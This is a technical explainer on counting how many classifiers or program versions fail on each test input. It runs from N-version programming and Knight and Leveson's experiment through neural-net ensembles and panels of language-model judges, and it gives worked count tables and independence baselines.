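# Counting how many classifiers fail on each input: measuring coincident failure

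## What is counted, and why error rates are not enough

Coincident failure is the failure of two or more programs on the same input. Engineers and machine-learning researchers measure it when several programs do the same job, because the reliability of the group depends on which inputs the programs get wrong as well as on how many mistakes they make. They run every program on the same test inputs, mark each answer right or wrong, and count how many programs failed on each input.

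The programs may be classifiers, which sort inputs into categories (such as recordings into ten spoken digits), or conventional software such as a flight controller. Each program is called a *version*, and the full set under test is the *pool*. Most reports on a pool give each version's error rate, the share of test inputs it gets wrong. Two pools can have identical error rates and still differ greatly in how often their versions fail on the same inputs.

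### Two pools with the same error rates

The table below gives an example with five versions, A to E, and ten inputs. A 1 stands for a failure and a 0 for a success, and the last column gives the total for each row.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | Failures (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
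| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Error rate** | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | |

This is a *failure matrix*. The name is the one that Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, use; Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had worked with the same ones and zeros nearly forty years earlier and called them scores. The sum of a row is the *failure count*, k. Sorting the inputs by failure count gives the *count table*, in which n_k is the number of inputs on which exactly k versions fail:

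| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n_k | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every failure in the pool occurs on input 3, 6 or 8. At least two versions fail on each of these inputs, so all three are cases of coincident failure. Every version fails on input 3, which makes it an *all-fail input*.

A *majority vote* among the five versions gives whatever answer more than half of them give. If each input has only two possible answers, the vote is wrong wherever three or more versions fail, which happens on inputs 3 and 6. On input 8, B and E fail, but A, C and D outvote them. The vote therefore errs on 20 percent of the inputs, which is no better than B, C or D alone and twice as often as A, so it would be better to use A alone.

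Here is another pool, with the same error rates but with the failures spread out.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | Failures (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
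| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Error rate** | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | |

The count table of the spread-out pool has a single entry, n_1 = 10. Exactly one of the five versions fails on each of the ten inputs, so the majority is always right.

A little arithmetic shows how much the error rates leave open. Each failure adds one to a column total and one to a row total, so the two sets of totals must agree:

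Σ k · n_k = f_A + f_B + f_C + f_D + f_E,

where f_A is the number of inputs on which A fails, and so on. Both sides equal 10 in both pools. Dividing by the number of inputs turns the right-hand side into the sum of the error rates and the left-hand side into the average failure count, which is 1 here. The error rates thus fix the average of the failure counts and say almost nothing about their spread. They do set some limits. All-fail inputs can make up at most 10 percent of the test, because each of them counts against A, the best version, as well as the others. A wrong majority needs three failures on one input, and with ten failures to go round that can happen on three inputs at most. Someone who knew only the five error rates could place the error rate of the vote anywhere between 0 and 30 percent.

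When there are more than two possible answers, three failing versions may give three different wrong answers, so no majority forms. Eckhardt and Lee still count this as coincident failure. They had critical systems in mind and assumed that no higher authority could make up for the loss of the function. If someone can step in, disagreement is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer.

### From N-version programming to neural networks

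Engineers already made hardware more reliable by installing several units and letting them vote, and the method grew out of an attempt to do the same with software. Hardware redundancy works largely because components wear out separately, but software does not wear out. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that software failures come from design faults that are present from the start and cause a failure when the right input arrives. Three copies of one program would contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs.

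In *N-version programming*, N separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All N programs run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces the idea to Chen and Avizienis, who proposed it in the late 1970s. If the programs failed independently, voting would make failures much rarer. For example, if each of three versions failed on one input in a thousand, the chance that at least two would fail on a given input would be 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million.

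Industry adopted multi-version programming before it was proven. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a pair of programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnected the system if their outputs diverged. Another pair ran railway signals around Gothenburg and turned them red on any disagreement. Advocates also hoped to save money, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. They expected that if two versions agreed, testers could take the output as correct without working out the right answer by hand, and that if the vote caught most mistakes, each version could be less reliable than a program running alone.

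Each of these arguments depended on separately written programs failing independently, or nearly so. Avizienis himself called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach. The early experiments could not settle it. In two of them, the researchers took agreement between versions as proof of correctness, so they would have missed any mistake the versions shared. In the mid-1980s Knight and Leveson tested the conjecture directly by running 27 versions on a million inputs, and counted far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee's theory gave a reason to expect this, since separately written versions will tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

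Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, recalls some dispute over the result, particularly over the use of students as programmers. Avizienis and his colleagues also pointed to their own experiment, in which two versions seldom contained the same fault. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that shared faults were the wrong thing to look at. A *fault* is a flaw in the program text and a *failure* is a wrong result on some input, and a voter compares only results. Many of the coincident failures in their own data came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The reply is persuasive, and it explains why the method counts failures first and looks for their causes afterwards. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues wrote that the assumption of independence had been shown "not to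 be tenable", but accepted that several versions usually bring some gain over one. The size of that gain was harder to establish, and still is.

Few projects could pay for several programming teams, so N-version programming had always been limited to a few critical systems. Neural networks made extra versions cheaper, because a researcher can produce one by training the network again with different data or starting values. In the 1990s Derek Partridge, Amanda Sharkey, Noel Sharkey and others applied the software engineers' ideas to them. Partridge and Krzanowski (1997), in *Software Diversity*, presented neural computing as an affordable way to build multiversion systems outside safety-critical work. The purpose of counting also changed, from testing an assumption about existing versions, as in the software experiments, to selecting versions. Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion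 Neural-Net Systems*, recommended making more networks than the system needed and then choosing the best subset.

In *Combining diverse neural nets*, Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) trained networks to diagnose combustion faults in a ship's diesel engine from simulated readings of pressure and temperature inside the cylinder. On average, the networks were correct on about 98 percent of 314 test cases. Networks trained on the same pressure data from different random starting weights failed on nearly the same cases. The correlation between their failures was above 0.9 for every pair, where 1 would mean identical failures and 0 no relation. Between networks trained on different kinds of reading, three quarters of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero. Using these correlations as a guide, they found three networks that, like the spread-out pool above, had no coincident failures on the test set,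 so the majority vote of the three was correct on every case.

Some of that success is built in, because the three networks were chosen for their results on that same test set. The vote was also right on all 100 cases of a second set, which is better evidence but still limited. If three networks each fail on two cases in a hundred and their failures are independent, they will seldom fail together in so small a sample. The result rules out the heavy overlap seen among the networks that shared their training data, but it could easily miss a mild overlap.

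### Present uses

Voting has become common again with large language models, which now often judge other models' output. Judges from different companies can fail on the same inputs, even though they look independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this by counting how many of nine models failed on each of 1,000 items. For each item, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Individual models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the items. The failure counts clustered at both extremes, with no judge wrong on 290 items and all nine wrong on 51. If the judges had failed independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli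 estimates that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. A third of the items came from the range where the human annotators disagreed most, so the reference answer sometimes won only narrowly, and a few of the 51 shared failures may partly reflect doubtful reference answers.

Ignoring the overlap can also distort the conclusions people draw from a panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. A test that treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. When the test treated each pair as one observation, the same votes gave a z-score of 1.52, below the threshold.

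Voting can still help when failures coincide. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They again found more coincident failures than independence would predict, but groups of three programs that voted failed, on average, about a third as often as single programs.

Designers of panels must decide which versions are worth combining, as the neural-network researchers did. Changing the random seed, the number that determines the random steps of training, still does little to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Picking different models helps, but their errors still overlap a good deal.

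For people subject to automated decisions, the inputs on which every classifier fails matter most. Toups and colleagues call these systemic failures and give the example of three firms that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates, an error rate of 20 percent. If all three firms reject the same two, those two are out of work. If each rejects a different pair, all ten can find a job, because a candidate rejected by one firm can go to another.

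To look for such cases, the researchers audited three commercial services for each of three tasks, which were recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the most accurate service failed on 21.7 percent of the recordings and all three failed on 12.9 percent, so switching to a rival would not have helped with nearly six in ten of the best service's mistakes. Lowering a service's error rate also does not necessarily reduce the number of inputs that every service fails. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 of its mistakes on one dataset, and its error rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. At least one rival had classified each of those 303 texts correctly, so the number of texts that all three services failed did not change. These are standard research datasets, not records of real customers, so the figures are a better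 guide to how the services' failures overlap than to how many people were harmed.

When every version fails on an input, the versions may be right and the answer key wrong, so the counts are also useful for auditing test sets. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks. They treated unanimous disagreement with the key as a warning sign in itself, set those items aside, and ranked the rest by how many models disagreed with the key. Leaving out items with no single defensible answer, 80 of the top 100 had a wrong label. A statistical method that also accounted for whether the stronger or weaker models disagreed raised the figure to 98. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged which labels were wrong by pooling the opinions of several strong models, so a mistake those models share could be counted as an error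 in the key.

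## Setting up the test and building the count table

Knight and Leveson ran their 27 programs on fifteen computers between May and September 1984. They faced most of the decisions involved in building a count table, and their choices are still a good starting point. Each program read simulated radar echoes for an imaginary anti-missile system, checked fifteen geometric conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote the other eighteen, all in Pascal and from the same specification.

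### Which versions enter the pool

A pool can be a sample from a larger population of versions or the exact set that someone means to use. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were a sample. Nobody planned to install them, and the experimenters wanted to learn about separately written programs in general. A study like that needs many versions, chosen without favoring the good ones. But Toups and colleagues tested commercial services that were already in use. An engineer with three models that will vote in a product is in the same position and should test those three, with the settings the product will use, though the results will be weak evidence about a fourth model.

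The results are much less certain if the 27 programs are treated as a random sample rather than a fixed set. Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, used Knight and Leveson's data to estimate that the programs failed with an average probability of 0.00070, and the estimate had a standard deviation of only 0.000006. They warned that this precision applies to the given set of programs and not to programmers in general. Knight and Leveson's totals for each version range from 0 to 9,656 failures. If the programs are a random sample of what such programmers write, these totals give a standard error of about 0.00036 for the average, nearly sixty times as large, because the sample includes only 27 programmers even though each program was tested on a million inputs.

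Near-duplicates can dominate a pool of language models, because many products run on the same few models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of AI agents. When both agents in a pair used the same model, one failed on 39.4 percent of tasks and the other on 37.2 percent. Independent agents with those failure rates would both fail on 14.6 percent of tasks, but these agents both failed on 36.3 percent. Of the tasks where at least one failed, both failed on nine in ten. Mistakes passed from one agent to the other cannot explain the whole effect, although in some pairs the first agent did hand its work to the second. Among pairs that worked in parallel on models from different vendors, where the link was weakest, the odds of one agent failing were still about eighteen times higher when the other had failed.

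A near-duplicate adds one to the failure count of almost every input that the other copy fails on. If someone added a copy of version A to the spread-out pool of five, input 3 would go from one failure to two, creating a coincident failure that reveals nothing new about the original five. Both copies belong in the pool if a product will run both. For learning about models in general, keeping one from each family is safer, as is publishing the table with and without the duplicates. Knight and Leveson considered a similar problem, that students at one university might think alike. In their preliminary analysis, every fault that versions shared involved programs from both universities.

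Some screening is usually necessary, since a program that barely works adds a failure to nearly every row. Knight and Leveson admitted a program once it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. This screen is fairly lenient, since a program that fails on 1 percent of inputs has a 13 percent chance of passing. The worst program in their pool, which failed 9,656 times in a million, had about a one in seven chance of passing.

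A stricter screen would have improved the programs but weakened the experiment, because the programs that passed would have shared fewer faults than programs normally do. If every program has to pass the same tests, any fault those tests expose disappears from the whole pool. Knight and Leveson therefore generated a different set of 200 tests for each program, and they explained in a reply to their critics that they had kept the sets small on purpose. Ron and colleagues also required 200 passes, and admitted 48 of 69 attempts. Anyone who screens should publish both the number of attempts and the number admitted, because the count table describes only the admitted versions.

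### Which inputs to use

Every version must run on the same inputs for the row totals to be meaningful. A version may still alter its input. Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, suggests making extra versions with little effort by adding noise to an image or shifting its pixels before passing it to a classifier. The alteration is then part of the version, and the row still belongs to the original image. When the inputs were varied in this way on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, at least one version was right on 99.58 percent of the images. Machida calls this figure the "coverage of errors", and subtracting it from 100 percent gives the share of inputs on which every version fails, here 0.42 percent. The best single classifier in Machida's comparison of algorithms was right on 98.91 percent of the images.

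The inputs should also be new to the models. A model that met a question in training may have memorised the answer, which lowers the failure count for that question. If all the models learned from the same web pages, the whole table shifts towards zero and understates how often they will fail on new inputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of national bodies that test AI, recommends keeping questions or answers private. The US standards agency NIST has set up a programme that evaluates models on data they could not have seen, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

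Testers can also contaminate a test by adjusting prompts until the models do well on certain questions, which then no longer give a fair result. The Network's guide advises tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another. The same precaution applies to choosing which versions to combine.

Ideally the test inputs are drawn at random from the *usage distribution*, the probabilities with which inputs will occur in practice. Knight and Leveson generated theirs at random, following a profile that people at Boeing thought realistic for this application. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so their failure rates are per unusual event. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of operation. In service the program would run every second, mostly on echoes that had hardly changed, so the failure rate per run would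 presumably be much lower.

Most benchmarks are not drawn from a clear usage distribution. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure needs a wider margin of error because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population. The same distinction applies to each row of a count table.

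A wider margin does not correct for inputs that were chosen because they are hard. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems assessed 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them, or 34 percent. The share among ordinary patients could be far smaller.

Including extra hard inputs can still make sense, since versions tend to fail together on them, as long as the tester weights the results to match real use. Suppose noisy recordings make up 10 percent of real use, and the test contains 500 noisy recordings and 500 clean ones. If every version fails on 20 of the noisy recordings and 1 of the clean ones, all-fail inputs make up 2.1 percent of the test. Weighted by use, the figure is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58%.

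### What serves as the correct answer

Knight and Leveson compared every output with that of a 28th program, the "gold" program. The gold program had already been run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, and Knight and Leveson reviewed its code in detail after translating it into Pascal. They conceded that all 28 programs might share a fault, though they thought this very unlikely. Such a fault would only mean that they had undercounted coincident failures.

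A fault in the gold program alone would have been more serious. On any input that triggered it, the comparison would have marked every correct version as wrong, producing a false all-fail input. This is very unlikely, because no more than eight of the 27 versions failed on any input. If the gold program had been wrong on an input, at least 19 separately written programs would have had to give exactly the same wrong output. This check is worth making in any experiment that relies on a reference program.

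Most tasks given to language models have no reference program, so the correct answers come from people or from another model acting as grader. The Network's guide advises testers to compare an automatic grader with human judgments on a representative sample. Grading errors matter more here than for a single error rate, because a wrong entry in the answer key marks every version that answers correctly as a failure, which can add to the all-fail row.

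Using the majority's answer as the key repeats the weakness of the early N-version experiments, which could not detect shared mistakes. Lee and Eckhardt accepted checking versions against one another in testing because they assumed the versions would hardly ever give identical wrong outputs. In *ClinEdge*, however, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. A majority key would have scored those systems as right and any system that chose the correct option as wrong.

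### What counts as a failure

Each of Knight and Leveson's programs produced 241 true-or-false results for every input. One was the decision to launch, and the other 240 were intermediate steps towards it. The experimenters recorded a failure if any of the 241 differed from the gold program's, or if the program crashed. This criterion is strict, since a program could get an intermediate result wrong and still make the right decision, but it reveals more faults and gives more failures to analyse. A critic objected to comparing all the results as a block, so Knight and Leveson repeated the vote on each result separately and got the same outcome.

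Too strict a definition of failure can count correct answers as failures. In the earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, some programs had appeared to fail only because they did the same arithmetic in a different order, which changed the rounding slightly. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers a function for comparing numbers to limited precision. A test of language models needs similar allowances. If the correct answer is "12", the tester must decide whether to accept "12.0" and "twelve", and apply that decision to every version. If graders award marks out of ten, the tester should fix the pass mark before seeing the results, because moving it can change every row of the table.

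The tester also has to decide how to count a version that gives no answer. One critic of the experiment held that a multiversion system produces a wrong result only if its versions make similar mistakes at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that if silence counted as satisfactory, anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it abort on every run. They are plainly right about flight controllers, but when a model can pass a hard case to a human expert, declining to answer may be the best response. The tester may therefore want two tables, one that counts refusals as failures and one that does not. The question did not arise for the failures in *ClinEdge*, because no system declined to answer or said it was unsure on any case it failed.

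When a result is missing because of a broken connection or another fault in the testing equipment, the tester should run the input again. Dropping every input with a missing result is risky because models may run out of time on the difficult inputs. It helps to store the answers as well as the ones and zeros, because a refusal, a badly formatted answer and a wrong answer all become a 1 in the failure matrix. Only the stored text will show which of these occurred, or whether several versions made the same mistake.

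### Answers that change between runs

Conventional programs usually give the same output each time they run on the same input, but one of Knight and Leveson's did not. One of its functions sometimes finished without setting a result, so the program used whatever value was already in memory. That value was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others, and the fault caused 607 failures in the million tests.

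Such variation is normal with language models. A model picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer every time. In practice its answers can still change, for example because the provider processes requests in batches. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these effects on several kinds of processor and found that they can noticeably change the text when the temperature is above zero. Short answers change less because they contain fewer tokens that could vary, which is one advantage of multiple-choice questions.

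Providers of the same model may also run it with different numerical precision or different limits on text length, which can affect its abilities. The tester should therefore treat a version as the model together with its provider, settings and date, and record all of them.

A single run per input cannot distinguish lasting weaknesses from chance failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the property on which they differ *outcome consistency*. Inconsistency particularly affects the all-fail row. If five models each have an independent 80 percent chance of failing on a question, all five will fail in about a third of runs, so the question will be an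 all-fail input in some tables and not in others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for each item because a single run cannot measure this noise, and the Princeton researchers use five.

If a version is run several times on an input, different ways of deciding whether it has failed can give very different results. The table shows the results for a version that answers a question wrong 40 percent of the time, if its runs are independent.

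| Rule | Chance that the version counts as failing |
|---|---|
| One run, which is wrong | 40% |
| At least three of five runs are wrong | 32% |
| At least one of five runs is wrong | 92% |
| All five runs are wrong | 1% |

The rule that a single wrong run counts as a failure corresponds to a measure called pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to estimate the chance that a task succeeds k times in a row (k there is the number of runs, not the failure count). This rule suits an agent that must do the same job every day without error. The most lenient rule, which requires only one success in five runs, suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works.

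The rule for handling repeated runs should match how people will use the system. If a product calls each model once per question, the tester should build a separate count table from each run and average the tables. Taking the majority of five runs before counting would describe a product that calls every model five times per question.

### Building the table

Once these decisions are in place, the counting is simple. For N versions and T inputs:

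1. Set n_0, n_1, … n_N to zero, along with a failure total f for each version.
2. Take an input, run every version on it and fill in its row of the failure matrix.
3. Add up the row to get k. Add 1 to n_k, and add 1 to the total of each version that failed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all T inputs.
5. Check that n_0 + n_1 + … + n_N = T, and that Σ k · n_k equals the sum of the version totals.

The check in step 5 can also restore missing rows. Knight and Leveson published the number of inputs on which two, three and up to eight versions failed, but left out the rows for k = 0 and k = 1. They did print the failure total for each version, and these add up to 18,962. The published rows account for

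2 × 551 + 3 × 343 + 4 × 242 + 5 × 73 + 6 × 32 + 7 × 12 + 8 × 2 = 3,756

of those failures. The remaining 15,206 must have occurred one at a time, so n_1 = 15,206. The published rows cover 1,255 inputs, which leaves 1,000,000 − 15,206 − 1,255 = 983,539 on which every version succeeded. The full table is below, with the first two rows derived in this way.

| Versions that failed (k) | Inputs (n_k) | 95% interval, per million inputs |
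|---|---|---|
| 0 (derived) | 983,539 | 983,290 to 983,790 |
| 1 (derived) | 15,206 | 14,970 to 15,450 |
| 2 | 551 | 506 to 599 |
| 3 | 343 | 308 to 381 |
| 4 | 242 | 212 to 274 |
| 5 | 73 | 57 to 92 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 to 45 |
| 7 | 12 | 6 to 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 to 7 |
| 9 to 27 | 0 | less than 3 |

Lee and Eckhardt give slightly different figures for the first two rows, 983,607 and 15,138, citing Knight and Leveson. Their version has 68 fewer failures than the published totals, and they do not explain the difference. The derived figures match those totals and are probably better. The discrepancy is less than half a percent of n_1 and does not affect the coincident failures.

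More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, and these inputs account for about a fifth of all the failures. Knight and Leveson went on to compare the 1,255 with the number expected by chance. The count for k = 1 is large in good part because of version 22, which failed 9,656 times. Other versions also failed on at most 1,255 of those inputs, so version 22 failed alone on at least 8,401, more than half of the k = 1 count.

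### How many inputs are needed

The test size needed depends on the rarest rows in the count table. A thousand inputs are enough to measure an error rate of 20 percent to within about 2.5 percentage points. Inputs on which every classifier fails may be much rarer, and a test of that size can easily contain none.

Finding none still puts a limit on how common they are. If a share p of all inputs defeats every version, the chance that T random inputs include none of them is (1 − p)^T. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

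(1 − p)^T = 0.05, so T × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/T. If none of 1,000 inputs makes every classifier fail, the true rate of such inputs is probably below 0.3 percent.

The same rule applies to anything that did not happen in the test. Passing 200 screening tests puts a program's failure rate below about 1.5 percent, and all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs were under that limit. A small test can prove little. Sharkey and Sharkey's vote made no mistakes on the 100 extra cases, but its error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which is worse than that of a typical single network in their study.

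A test needs at least 3/r inputs to show that the all-fail rate is below some limit r, and it is wise to plan for more. With exactly 3/r inputs, the test cannot show this if even one input makes every classifier fail. That will happen about a quarter of the time even if the pool's true all-fail rate is only a tenth of r.

When a row contains only a few inputs, the usual margin of two standard errors does not work. For the two inputs that defeated eight of Knight and Leveson's programs, it gives a range of about −1 to 5 per million, but a rate can't be negative. An *exact binomial interval* avoids this. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have the same chance. For two inputs in a million, the interval is 0.2 to 7 per million, so the true rate could be several times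 higher or lower than the observed one. *ClinEdge* reports an interval of 20 to 52 percent for 11 cases out of 32, close to the exact interval of 19 to 53 percent. A row needs about 100 inputs for its rate to be known to within 20 percent.

These formulas assume that the inputs are independent draws. Ten frames from the same video, or ten questions about the same passage, are closer to one input than to ten, so a test with such groups needs wider intervals. A larger test also can't make up for a biased grader, because a model that tends to favour one version when marking answers will do so on every new input too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only adding more judges reduces this kind of error.

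For the most critical systems, no practical test is large enough. As Knight and Leveson noted in their reply, US aviation rules in practice allow a critical system at most one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/T rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates for any software, including systems of several versions. Multiplying the versions' separate failure rates would avoid such long tests if the versions failed independently, but they pointed out that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates either.

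## Comparing the counts with chance

Classifiers that fail independently still sometimes fail on the same input. If two classifiers each get one input in five wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one input in twenty-five. A count of coincident failures therefore means little unless it is compared with the count expected from independent classifiers with the same error rates. The table of these expected counts is the *independence baseline*.

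### Calculating the baseline

Let f_j be the error rate of version j, and let P_j(k) be the probability that exactly k of the first j versions fail on an input. This can happen in two ways. Either k of the first j − 1 versions fail and version j succeeds, or k − 1 of them fail and version j fails too. If version j fails independently of the others, then

P_j(k) = (1 − f_j) · P_{j−1}(k) + f_j · P_{j−1}(k − 1).

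The calculation starts from P_0(0) = 1, because no failures are possible with no versions. Any term with an impossible k is zero. Applying the formula once for each version gives the *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which extends the binomial distribution to versions with unequal error rates. Multiplying each probability by the number of inputs gives the expected counts.

Versions A and B of the five-version pools have error rates of 10 and 20 percent, so the formula gives a 72 percent chance that neither fails, a 26 percent chance that exactly one does and a 2 percent chance that both do. Including C, D and E in the calculation gives the top row of this table, for ten inputs.

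| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent | 3.23 | 4.16 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| First pool | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread-out pool | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither pool looks independent. The first has more inputs at the two ends of the table than independence predicts. In the spread-out pool, the versions never failed together, whereas independent versions would have done so on two or three inputs. Voting therefore works better in the spread-out pool than it would with independent versions.

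### Shuffling the failure matrix

With only ten inputs, luck could account for some of these differences. To estimate how much, one can shuffle each column of the failure matrix separately, add up the rows, record the new count table, and repeat this several thousand times. Shuffling keeps each version's number of failures the same but removes any connection between the failures of different versions. The average of the shuffled tables matches the Poisson-binomial baseline, and their spread shows how far a table of independent versions can differ from it by chance. If only 1 percent of the shuffles contain at least as many all-fail inputs as the real table, chance is a poor explanation for the real number.

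The five-version pools are small enough to work out by hand. Version A fails on only one input, so a shuffle creates an all-fail input only if the other four versions also fail there. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or about one shuffle in 400. The spread-out pool's even pattern is also rare, occurring in about one shuffle in 1,400. When inputs come in related groups, the shuffle should move whole groups, or it will understate how much chance can affect the counts.

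For two versions there is an exact formula. If they fail on F_i and F_j of T inputs, shuffling gives an average overlap of F_i · F_j / T, with variance

F_i · F_j · (T − F_i) · (T − F_j) / (T² · (T − 1)).

The z-score is the observed overlap minus the expected overlap, divided by the square root of the variance. In small tests, the shuffles are a better guide than the z-score. In the first pool, for example, B fails on two inputs and E on three, and they share two failures, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The z-score is 2.3, which normally counts as significant, but one shuffle in fifteen produces the same overlap.

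Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, applied this formula to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 contest problems. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. On the ordinary tests, the failures of an average of 65.9 percent of pairs of programs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. On the edge cases, the average was 71.8 percent. The choice of model affected this overlap most. The average z-score was 0.80 between programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 between programs from two of the weaker models.

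The average z-score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, and the researchers concluded that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. Most of that rise probably comes from the larger number of tests. A z-score grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so the same degree of overlap that gives 2.04 on ten tests would give about 3.0 on twenty.

Tests on pairs can also miss patterns in the whole pool. Suppose three versions each fail on half the inputs, and every pair fails together on a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. These figures fit a pool in which every input has either no failures or exactly two, so there are no all-fail inputs. They also fit a pool in which every input has either one failure or three, with all three versions failing on a quarter of the inputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general result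 that pairwise figures cannot determine the all-fail rate for three or more versions, so only the full count table can safely support a statement about all-fail inputs.

### Knight and Leveson's test

Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which two or more of their 27 programs failed and compared that count with the independence baseline. Applying the recursion to their published failure totals gives the expected counts below.

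| Versions that failed (k) | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| 1 | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 343 |
| 4 or more | 0.001 | 361 |

Independent programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, and the real ones did so on 1,255. If each input has a probability P of defeating two or more independent programs, the number of such inputs in T tests has mean T · P and variance T · P · (1 − P). The test statistic is therefore

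z = (1,255 − 127) / √127 ≈ 100,

where the factor 1 − P is too close to 1 to matter. Knight and Leveson published a value of 100.5. Independent programs would exceed 2.33 only once in a hundred such experiments, so they rejected independence with about as much confidence as a statistical test can give.

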